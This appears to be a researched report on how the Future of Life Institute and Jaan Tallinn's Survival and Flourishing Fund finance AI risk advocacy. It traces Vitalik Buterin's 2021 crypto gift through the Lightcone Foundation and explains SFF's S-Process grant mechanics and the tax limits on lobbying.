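# The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn as funders of AI risk advocacy

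## The two funders and the kinds of advocacy they can pay for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that makes grants, runs public campaigns and presses governments over the dangers of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and now gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Both spend part of their money on advocacy, which aims to change public opinion, law or company conduct. Much of it also goes to other work, including technical AI research, biosecurity and longevity science.

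### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn founded FLI in 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. The same five people make up FLI's board today. FLI's *Our people* page lists Tegmark as chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Chita-Tegmark as secretary.

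Soon after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded, Elon Musk provided seed money for what its *Finances* page calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI has since received more than 1,800 donations. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency in 2021. FLI now refuses money from governments, big technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Musk's AI company among those it refuses.

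FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff. Recent issues of the Future of Life Institute newsletter describe work on an AI safety index, a hub for AI litigation, an amicus brief (an outsider's argument to a court) in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, and an assembly in Washington.

### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

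Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and is a former investor director of DeepMind, according to his biography on the website of SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI (*Jaan Tallinn*). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Tallinn was an early donor to the study of such risks, and the introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) already credits him with putting his reputation and money behind it. He also invests in AI companies and holds shares in Anthropic.

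*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, plus $2 million in overheads and software. For that year, his five-year pledge committed him to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency, which came to $42 million.

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had been making grants with Tallinn's donations. In 2019 BERI put about $2 million of that money into starting SFF, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up the new body with Tallinn's support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" and has no endowment. It collects applications and organises outside evaluators, who recommend grants through a procedure called the S-Process, and donors then decide what to pay. A separate company,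 Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software and pays some of the grants, with Tallinn as its primary client. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it generally does not track what recipients do after a grant, so its records are good evidence of who was meant to get money but not of what the grants achieved.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds have grown quickly. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page lists $2.01 million for the late 2019 round and $19.86 million for the 2024 main round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.33 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. The 2026 main round reached $63.64 million.

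Tallinn's money accounts for only part of that last jump. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its 2026 round, it named him as the only funder, but the results also list the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The grants in the table add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and about $29 million from Moskovitz. Some $9 million of Tallinn's share is in Matching Pledges, which he pays only if recipients raise money from other donors. Tallinn is still SFF's main funder since it began, but his lead in the latest round was small.

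### How the two are linked, and how large they are

Tallinn has donated to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the past. He is also one of its five directors, and takes part in its decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI says Buterin has no formal or informal role in those decisions.

Money has also passed between the two. Grants to FLI in SFF's 2019 and 2020 rounds total $640,000, of which $377,000 came directly from Tallinn, $253,000 from SFF's own account and $10,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The EA Forum entry gives $500,000, which matches the total without the first half of 2020. In 2024 FLI joined an SFF round as a funder, contributing $1 million for work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips that would let outsiders check or limit how the chips are used. These sums are small compared with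 the funders' budgets, and the $640,000 is less than 2% of what FLI spent in 2025.

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the name change to its growing number of donors, though most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. SFF's 2025 round and FLI's grants that year total about $61 million, roughly a sixth of Coefficient's 2025 figure. The gap in AI funding is wider than this, since SFF's total includes biosecurity and Coefficient's does not. But Coefficient's figure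 covers research, security and training, so it does not show which funder spends the most on campaigning.

### What each legal form allows

The legal form of an organisation partly determines what a gift to it can fund. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It must stay out of elections, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. Political Law Briefing (2026) describes the lobbying rule as a vague test of facts and circumstances. The tax authority, the IRS, considers the hours staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income.

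Most charities can opt for a clearer rule, the "expenditure test", which looks only at spending. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page, a charity that spends up to $500,000 a year may spend 20% of that on lobbying. The permitted share falls as the budget grows, and the allowance is capped at $1 million. For an organisation with FLI's 2025 budget, the cap would be about 2% of spending.

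A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. One large example is Public First Action, which argues for AI safety rules (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Unlike a 501(c)(3), it can have ties to political action committees, which spend on elections. It has ties to three: one supports Republicans, one supports Democrats and one is bipartisan.

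Some organisations have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety (2025), a research and advocacy group with Tallinn on its board, is a 501(c)(3), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4). The Action Fund dates from 2023, when it had two employees and revenue of $718,870. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which summarises its tax filings, lists lobbying for legislation as one of its main programmes. SFF treats the two as separate applicants. Its 2024 main round recommended $1,146,000 for the Center and $1,621,000 for the Action Fund, and in 2025 it recommended $289,000 and $772,000 respectively. The arm that can lobby freely received the larger recommendation in both years, which would not be visible in a single total for "the Center for AI Safety". In a study of donor-advised funds and politically active charities, Flannery and Mittendorf count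 a 501(c)(4) affiliate's election work as political engagement by the charity.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives the money, takes the tax deduction immediately and later recommends who should receive it, though the sponsor makes the final decision. SFF keeps such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The sponsor checks recipients before it pays, which can add one to three months. Because the sponsor is a charity, it cannot pay for election campaigns and has to be careful with grants to a 501(c)(4). SFF also sends some grants through other donor-advised funds and through Survival and Flourishing Corp. SFF's public table has a column for the donor but not for the account that paid, so it does not show the route the Action Fund's money took.

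A project without its own charity status can receive a grant through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds the money for it. SFF will not recommend money for an individual researcher who lacks such a sponsor. Sponsorship makes grants harder to trace. SFF's 2025 round recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation, but the receiving charity was the Hack Foundation, so someone searching tax filings under the institute's own name could easily miss the grant.

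### What counts as advocacy

Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in everyday speech. It generally means communications that aim to influence specific legislation, as the Rose Foundation's *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021) explains. An advertisement can count as lobbying if it asks viewers to back a named bill, but normally not if it only warns about AI in general terms.

Whether advocacy counts as lobbying can make a large difference to how much FLI, itself a 501(c)(3), may spend on it. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced Protect What's Human, a campaign that could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. If all of that went to lobbying, it would be eight times the most that the expenditure test allows any charity to spend in a year. The test sets no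 such limit on general public communication.

The other kinds of work are easier to tell apart, at least in theory. Technical researchers look for ways to build and test AI systems that do what people intend. Policy work involves analysing possible rules and briefing officials, often without taking sides on a particular bill. Grassroots groups, which rely on volunteers and members, organise most protests. The best-known of these groups in AI risk advocacy is PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. In its 2026 round, SFF recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI's global organisation.

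Advocacy in the strict sense covers organisations that mainly try to persuade or pressure, through lobbying, public campaigns, protest, and lawsuits that aim to change the law or a company's behaviour. In SFF's 2025 round, these include the Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute and Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns for AI laws. The wide sense adds organisations that mainly supply facts and arguments, such as policy institutes, advisers to governments and journalism programmes. Examples are the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute ($756,000 in 2025), and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000). Neither sense includes technical research groups or biosecurity projects like SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA.

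SFF gives nearly all its money as "general support", which recipients may spend on anything they do, so its grants have to be sorted by organisation rather than by stated purpose. Legal form does not settle how to classify an organisation, since a 501(c)(3) can campaign and a 501(c)(4) can do research, and some organisations fit neither group well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked for most of its history on the mathematics of making AI safe, and now argues in public for an international halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for the institute, most of it as a Matching Pledge. That is nearly 5% of the round, and the strict count changes by that much depending on how the institute is classified.

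## What accounts and tax filings show about the 2021 cryptocurrency gift

Until 2021 FLI was a small charity. It raised about $13.5 million in its first seven years and reported no salaries for 2020, according to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of US charities' tax returns. For 2021 it reported $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all of it cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. That gift still appears to pay for almost everything FLI does, although most of the money left FLI's own accounts in 2022.

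### How the tokens became dollars

The anonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" (a cryptocurrency that began as a joke), sent half of its total supply to Buterin's wallet without being asked. The developers of at least two other dog-themed coins did the same, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. They apparently wanted publicity, since buyers might trust a coin more if a co-founder of Ethereum owned a large share of it.

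In May 2021 Buterin began to get rid of the tokens. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) summarises his March 2026 post about this, in which he also objected to FLI's later turn towards political campaigning. To reach the tokens, Buterin needed two 78-digit numbers. One was on a paper in his backpack, and his stepmother read him the other from a closet in Canada. He sold what he could for ether, gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis.

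Buterin destroyed most of his Shiba Inu tokens, which the story of an even split leaves out. DL News' *Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*, an investigation of CryptoRelief's finances, found that he sent CryptoRelief about 5% of all Shiba Inu in existence. He destroyed about 40% by sending it to an address that nobody can use. That left him roughly another 5%, enough for a gift of similar size to FLI.

The value of such a gift is hard to state. CryptoRelief's Shiba Inu was worth $1.02 billion at the market price. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) gave an estimate of $1.2 billion, which included other meme tokens. Both figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, which assumes that every token could be sold at that price. In a thin market, a large seller soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower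 and lower offers.

By Buterin's 2026 account, he expected FLI to get $10–25 million for its tokens, but it got about $500 million. He already doubted in June 2021 that such tokens could be sold for anything near their paper value. In a podcast that month, quoted by DL News, he said his dog tokens were worth $7 billion on paper but that selling just $1 million of them would crash the market.

CryptoRelief's sale suggests how Buterin could have been so wrong. Wintermute, a British trading firm, offered to sell the tokens at cost and sold them in batches on several exchanges. Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, thought it could recover about half of the paper value at best. DL News saw a receipt for $463.9 million in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose price tracks the dollar. That is about 45% of the paper value and close to the sum Buterin gives for FLI.

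In its accounts, FLI does not name the firm that sold its tokens. DL News traced $1.5 million of CryptoRelief's money to a wallet belonging to Alameda Research, the trading firm connected to the collapsed exchange FTX. The transfers took place in late April 2021, before Buterin's Shiba Inu gift.

### Why the figures for the gift differ

InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website about advocacy groups, puts the gift to FLI at $665.8 million. FLI's 2021 tax return lists total contributions of $670,530,459, so $665.8 million is probably the value FLI recorded for the tokens when they arrived. The remaining roughly $4.7 million would have come from other donors.

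The return gives FLI's revenue for the same year as only $549.5 million, because the tax form subtracts losses on the sale of assets:

$670.5 million (contributions) + $2.6 million (investment income) − $123.6 million (loss on sales) = $549.5 million

The revenue figure is therefore not a second estimate of the gift's value. If the whole loss came from selling the tokens, FLI received about $542 million for them. It could have received less if it kept some of the cryptocurrency into 2022 and sold it at a further loss. By the end of 2022, it had only $28,400 in digital assets. Buterin's figure of "roughly $500 million" is consistent with these numbers, but the returns are not detailed enough to confirm it.

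If FLI and CryptoRelief received equal shares, it is odd that FLI's was valued at $665.8 million and CryptoRelief's at more than $1 billion. The price may have fallen before FLI's share arrived, or FLI may have applied a discount for the thin market. The totals on the return are not enough to tell which.

The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in Malwa's headline combines both halves of the gift. CryptoRelief's half paid for medical work in India and for Balvi, Buterin's research initiative. FLI's half came to about $500 million and soon shrank.

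### The fall in FLI's net assets

The table shows FLI's finances, in millions of dollars, starting the year before the gift. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from FLI's tax returns, and the later ones come from its accounts.

| Year | Contributions | Dividends and interest | Gain or loss on investments | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
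|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 2.6 | −123.6 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 4.4 | −150.8 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 4.3 |

In 2022 FLI's net assets fell by $525.5 million. Grants of $372.7 million and running costs of $6.3 million account for all but about $150 million of the fall. The rest came from a loss on investments, which FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 list as $150,826,323. This loss was 28% of what FLI owned at the start of the year, and nearly twice its total spending over the next three years.

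FLI's tax return shows that $90.0 million of the loss came from assets that it sold in 2022. The other $60.8 million must have come from a fall in the value of assets that it did not sell, some of which may have been shares that it gave away later in the year. Share and cryptocurrency prices both fell steeply in 2022. FLI's summary statements do not list its holdings, so they do not show how much of the loss came from each.

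### Who received the 2022 grants

FLI's accounts list the $372.7 million as "grants to charitable organizations". At least half of it went to two new charities with close ties to FLI's board.

The larger recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, which dates from 2022 and has an address in Sparks, Nevada. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The foundation's 2022 tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows that it received $162,587,667 from related organisations and nothing from anyone else. Kindora, a database for people seeking grants, lists a grant from FLI of exactly this amount "to establish the Lightcone Foundation". About $112.6 million of that amount was in publicly traded securities.

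At the end of 2022 Lightcone had $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with $11.6 million in privately held companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. It had no employees. All four of its directors came from FLI's board of five, and Lightcone counted only one of them as independent. Max Tegmark was president, Anthony Aguirre secretary and Meia Chita-Tegmark treasurer. These three each reported working one hour a week for Lightcone and 39 for related organisations, while Jaan Tallinn, the fourth director, reported a tenth of an hour for each.

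The second recipient was the Future of Life Foundation, another new charity, which received $25,025,000. Lightcone is a "supporting organisation", a type of charity that exists to help one or more other charities. On its return, it names the Foundation, not FLI, as the charity it supports, and a majority of its directors also served on the Foundation's board.

Lightcone has still made grants to others under this arrangement. It explains in its tax return that such grants can support the mission of the Future of Life Foundation, which Lightcone shares. Its later grants to FLI have the same stated purpose.

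Lightcone made only one grant in 2022, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Lightcone wrote that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has an account at the foundation, but Lightcone's return does not connect the two accounts, and a grant to the foundation should not count as a grant to Tallinn's fund.

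Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation together received $187.6 million of FLI's 2022 grants. FLI's summary accounts do not list the recipients of the other $185.1 million. Impala, another grants database, lists $14.7 million from FLI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation but gives no year. Even if FLI paid all of it in 2022, the recipients of about $170 million would still be unidentified. The best place to look for them is the grant schedule of FLI's full 2022 tax return, where charities must list any US organisation that received more than $5,000.

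The databases are weak evidence. Kindora dates the two founding grants to 2025, although Lightcone reported its grant in 2022. Impala lists Lightcone's total from FLI as $56.5 million, about a third of the amount on Lightcone's return. The $162.6 million figure is reliable because FLI and Lightcone reported the same amount, to the dollar. The $25 million figure for the Future of Life Foundation has not been matched in this way.

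There is less evidence about who controls the money today than about who controlled it in 2022. According to the notes in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Financial Statements* for 2025, its executive director, Aguirre, sits on the boards of both Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora still lists Tegmark as Lightcone's leader. FLI's leaders therefore very probably still direct the money, but these documents do not list either charity's full current board.

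### How FLI can have large contributions and little fundraising

The Future of Life Institute reported $45.2 million in contributions for 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. On its website, however, it describes its 2025 fundraising as "limited" and says "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending.

The auditors' note on related organisations reconciles the two statements. Of the $45,234,659 in contributions, $45,197,838 came from Lightcone, and everyone else gave $36,821. FLI has also disclosed Lightcone's funding in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Its entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists Lightcone as the source of about €38.46 million in 2025 and describes the money as an unrestricted donation.

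Lightcone and FLI are separate legal entities, so when Lightcone pays FLI, Lightcone records a grant and FLI records a contribution. Economically, the payment is closer to a withdrawal from savings. If the two charities published combined accounts, the payment would cancel out and readers would see a fund getting smaller.

Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 also include smaller gifts of investments, worth $4,250,000 and $21,050,000, without naming the donor. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* page lists grants from Lightcone to FLI of the same amounts.

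| Year | Total contributions to FLI | From Lightcone | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 |
| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 |

FLI's public statements about its income match the last column. According to InfluenceWatch, FLI said its 2023 income was $624,714, including $600,000 from one person. For 2024, FLI put its income from "individual and new donors" at $85,000 and said the rest of its spending came "out of our endowment". Neither the statements nor the accounts are false, but each can mislead if read alone. The accounts suggest that FLI found a generous new donor in 2025, while the website suggests that FLI itself holds an endowment, when it had only $4.3 million in net assets at the end of that year.

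The table also shows how little FLI depends on outside donors. In these three years it spent about $80 million, and donors other than Lightcone gave less than $750,000. Nearly all its money has come from one related fund, although FLI has said that it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base". In 2022, at least, all the contributions that fund received came from within the same family of charities.

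"Endowment" can refer to two kinds of fund. In a true endowment, the donor requires the charity to preserve the original sum and spend only the returns. "Funds functioning as an endowment" are money that a charity's board has chosen to save and may decide to spend. FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional, which suggests that it is the second kind. But Lightcone reported on its 2022 return that it held neither kind, and it classed all its net assets as subject to donor restrictions. It may have changed that classification since then. In any case, FLI reported no restriction on the money it received in 2025.

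According to the auditors' notes, Aguirre also sits on the boards of several other related organisations: Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. Some of the related organisations share staff and other costs with FLI, so they and FLI owe each other money. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, and FLI owed it $430,343. The Beneficial AI Foundation owed FLI $163,034. These debts are ordinary and much smaller than Lightcone's grant. FLI also paid $333,185 in consulting fees to one board member and $470,826 in salary costs for one board member. The notes do not give names.

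### The size and purpose of the remaining money

FLI's accounts show when Lightcone pays FLI, but not how much Lightcone has left. Its last balance in the detailed return is the $147.7 million at the end of 2022. Kindora lists nine later grants, worth $46.0 million, which seem to cover 2023 and 2024:

| Recipient | Total of later grants from Lightcone |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $25,300,000 |
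| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10,750,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8,003,000 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1,890,000 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | $40,000 |

If Lightcone paid out this $46.0 million and then $45.2 million to FLI in 2025, it would have had about $56.5 million left, not counting investment returns, new gifts or further grants. Kindora's page has an unlabelled figure of $174.4 million, apparently Lightcone's assets, while Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* lists Lightcone at $78.7 million, also without a label or a date. To hold $174.4 million, Lightcone would have needed large investment gains or new donations after 2022.

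The difference affects how long FLI can continue at its present size. If Lightcone keeps giving $45 million a year, $56.5 million would last about fifteen months and $174.4 million nearly four years. FLI says the gift provides "long-term stability", which would be hard to defend if only $56.5 million remained, unless FLI found other donors or cut its spending. The total could be larger than either figure, because it should include whatever money remains with the Future of Life Foundation, the donor-advised fund and the unidentified recipients of the 2022 grants.

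The purpose of the money is even harder to determine. Lightcone's tax returns give the same description, "charitable work in support of the Future of Life Foundation's mission", for a grant to FLI and a grant to the Improve the News Foundation. Once money enters a donor-advised fund, Lightcone's return does not list the final recipients. CryptoRelief's half of the tokens is easier to trace because it published its wallet addresses and a list of 83 donations. DL News used these to confirm that 57 of CryptoRelief's 60 recipients had received their money.

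The gap matters most for lobbying. Lightcone reported no lobbying in 2022, but that does not cover lobbying by the organisations it pays. FLI's notes list Future of Life Action and Research as a related organisation that owed FLI $2,883. They do not give its legal form or budget, so they cannot show whether any of Buterin's gift has reached an organisation that may lobby without limit.

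## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns evaluators' judgments into grants

Tallinn leaves most of the judging of applicants to two groups of outsiders. Speculators decide which applicants can enter a grant round, and Recommenders rate those applicants in detail. Software then turns the ratings into proposed grants. Tallinn helps choose both groups, decides how much money each Recommender directs, and can change the proposed grants.

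### Application and Speculation Grants

Applicants fill in one form, which automatically includes a request for a Speculation Grant. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who weigh the fund's mission and Tallinn's priorities alongside their own reasons. Some Speculators are anonymous. Most successful applicants receive the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

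An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to enter the round. The minimum in 2024 was $10,000, according to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in four SFF rounds and has also been a Speculator. He calls the requirement a strong quality filter. SFF tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Applications without one rarely reach the evaluators, so this figure is not a success rate. A Recommender can add such an application to the round by "whitelisting" it, but this seldom happens.

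SFF later deducts the Speculation Grant from the amount the full round recommends. If the early grant was larger, the recipient keeps the larger sum. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety already had a Speculation Grant of $433,911, so it was due that sum rather than the $289,000 the round recommended. Speculators have budgets, and they get money back, sometimes more than they gave, if Recommenders rate their grants highly, so they have a reason to back groups they expect Recommenders to like.

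### How Recommenders rate applicants

SFF draws up a list of candidate Recommenders with the funder and invites people from it. The twelve in 2025 included Zvi, the podcaster Nathan Labenz and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Three others chose to remain anonymous.

Recommenders give each application they evaluate a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, depending on how much money the group already has. The curve usually slopes down, since a group might make excellent use of its first $100,000 and much poorer use of its fifth $100,000.

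The Recommenders then discuss their ratings, which in 2024 took three or four three-hour meetings. They vote on which topics to discuss, and can change their curves until the end of the last meeting. To calculate the grants, the software takes the Recommenders in turn until their budgets run out, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains. On each turn, it gives some of a Recommender's budget to the applicant to which that Recommender would most value giving the next dollar. Zvi puts the amount at $1,000 a turn.

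A simplified example shows how this affects a group with only one supporter. Suppose Recommenders A and B have $150,000 each. Let x and y be the amounts, in thousands of dollars, that A has given to groups X and Y. A values the next dollar to X at 10 − x/20, and the next dollar to Y at 4 − y/20. B sees no value in X and wants to give everything to Y. For now, each ignores what the other gives.

A gives to X first, because A values the first dollar to X at 10 and the first dollar to Y at 4. After $120,000, the value of another dollar to X has also fallen to 4. A then splits the remaining $30,000 equally, for a total of $135,000 to X and $15,000 to Y. At that point, A values another dollar to either one at 3.25. B's $150,000 brings Y's total to $165,000.

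X gets $135,000 even though B thinks it is worthless. If SFF required both Recommenders to agree, X would get nothing.

The real process differs in that the software also counts the money that other Recommenders have already given. B now gives Y $1,000 each time A gives X $1,000, so A's value for Y falls as fast as A's value for X and stays below it. A gives the full $150,000 to X, and Y gets $150,000, all from B. A group with one determined supporter may therefore get less from other Recommenders who value it, since they can spend their budgets elsewhere.

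SFF intends this result. In its announcement of the 2025 round, it says the system generally favours applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly "disendorse" it, which adds an asterisk to its entry but does not block it. In 2025, at least two Recommenders disendorsed a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. No AI advocacy group received an asterisk in the 2024 or 2025 results.

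### Tallinn's weights and final changes

In the example, A and B have equal budgets. In a real round, Tallinn draws a curve for each Recommender that shows how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar. The software can then simulate how the grants would change if he divided the money differently, which is why SFF calls the procedure the "Simulation Process". Recommenders do not know their budgets until the end.

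The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an example of such a simulation. With an extra $5 million in the round, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received another $90,000. With an extra $15 million, it would have received another $840,000, more than doubling its recommendation. Tallinn's curves covered only the first $5 million of extra money, so SFF had to extend them to simulate the rest.

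Tallinn can adjust the software's results and fund groups that the process did not recommend. In the second round of 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. Tegmark and Tallinn are both directors of FLI.

In the same round, FLI funded about $1.5 million of grants to four organisations. One was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, for which the table lists $769,000 from FLI and $60,000 from Tallinn through the S-Process. Two funders can therefore make different grants even when they use the same Recommenders, though part of the difference may only reflect how they split the funding for groups they both wanted to support.

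Some SFF money never goes through this procedure. In 2024 SFF set up an Initiative Committee, which initiates grants without asking for applications, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF still advises people who want to propose a grant to use the ordinary form.

### Tracks and the average Recommender

SFF added two specialised panels in 2024. Freedom Track Recommenders give extra attention to projects that prevent AI from concentrating power or that protect individual liberties. Fairness Track Recommenders look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. The Main Track has no special theme, and Recommenders on every track can evaluate every eligible application. In 2026 SFF planned three separate rounds, worth $2–4 million each, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

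The fund also simulates an evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of all the other Recommenders' curves. This helps groups that many Recommenders like moderately. In the worked example, its value for the first dollar to X would be 5, the average of A's 10 and B's zero.

The table shows what each track recommended in 2025.

| Track | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Average per Recommender |
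|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.50 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.66 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |
| Synthetic Mean | simulated | none given | $3.58 million | – |

The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed three and a half times the upper end of SFF's estimate. On average, each directed nearly eight times as much as a Fairness Track Recommender. The two tracks had been much closer a year earlier, at $3.29 million and $2.26 million, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

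Tallinn's curves set the budgets, so the most likely explanation is that he particularly trusted the three people on the Freedom Track. Interest in freedom as a theme explains much less, because applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million from all the Recommenders together. SFF warns that Recommenders crossed track boundaries so often in 2025 that the distinctions became less meaningful. It does not publish Tallinn's curves, so outsiders cannot check how he weighted each person.

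The 2025 results also suggest that campaign groups rely more on support from individual evaluators than policy institutes and journalism programmes do. The Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied 57% of the recommendation for the Centre for the Governance of AI and 51% for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, but only 13% for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 6% for the AI Policy Institute and nothing for Encode. These are only five organisations, but the pattern would fit evaluators disagreeing more about campaigning than about research and reporting. If so, a fund that required consensus would probably give less to campaigns.

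### Matching Pledges

In 2025 SFF began offering Matching Pledges, which it hopes will bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on SFF. The applicant chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each dollar it raises elsewhere. FAR AI, a research organisation, chose the lowest rate and would have to raise about $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 for each dollar, so it needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

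Applicants that accepted matching got a boost in the software's evaluations, which counted the outside money as part of the benefit, but they risked getting less. About $8.8 million, or a quarter, of the 2025 round was new Matching Pledges, so SFF's announced total is higher than what recipients were certain to get.

### MIRI and the conflict-of-interest rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received one of the largest recommendations in 2025, at $1,607,000. Almost all of it, $1,561,000, came from Freedom Track Recommenders, and the other $46,000 came from the Main Track. The Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed nothing. Of the total, $1,392,000 was a Matching Pledge, which MIRI could claim in full only by raising the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025. The remaining $215,000 equals the amount of its Speculation Grant.

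In 2024 the round had recommended only $54,000 for MIRI, all of it from the Freedom Track. At least two of that track's three members, Zvi and Nell Watson, served in both years, so the change did not come from a new panel. The track's total grew about fourfold, but its support for MIRI grew 29-fold, so at least one of its members probably came to value MIRI's work more. The boost for accepting a Matching Pledge may also have helped.

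Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were MIRI's president and chief executive. SFF has a procedure for such conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared them at the start, and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but had to stay out of the rest of the discussion and could not fund the applicant. Zvi writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core process has since stayed the same, apart from the added Speculation Grant stage.

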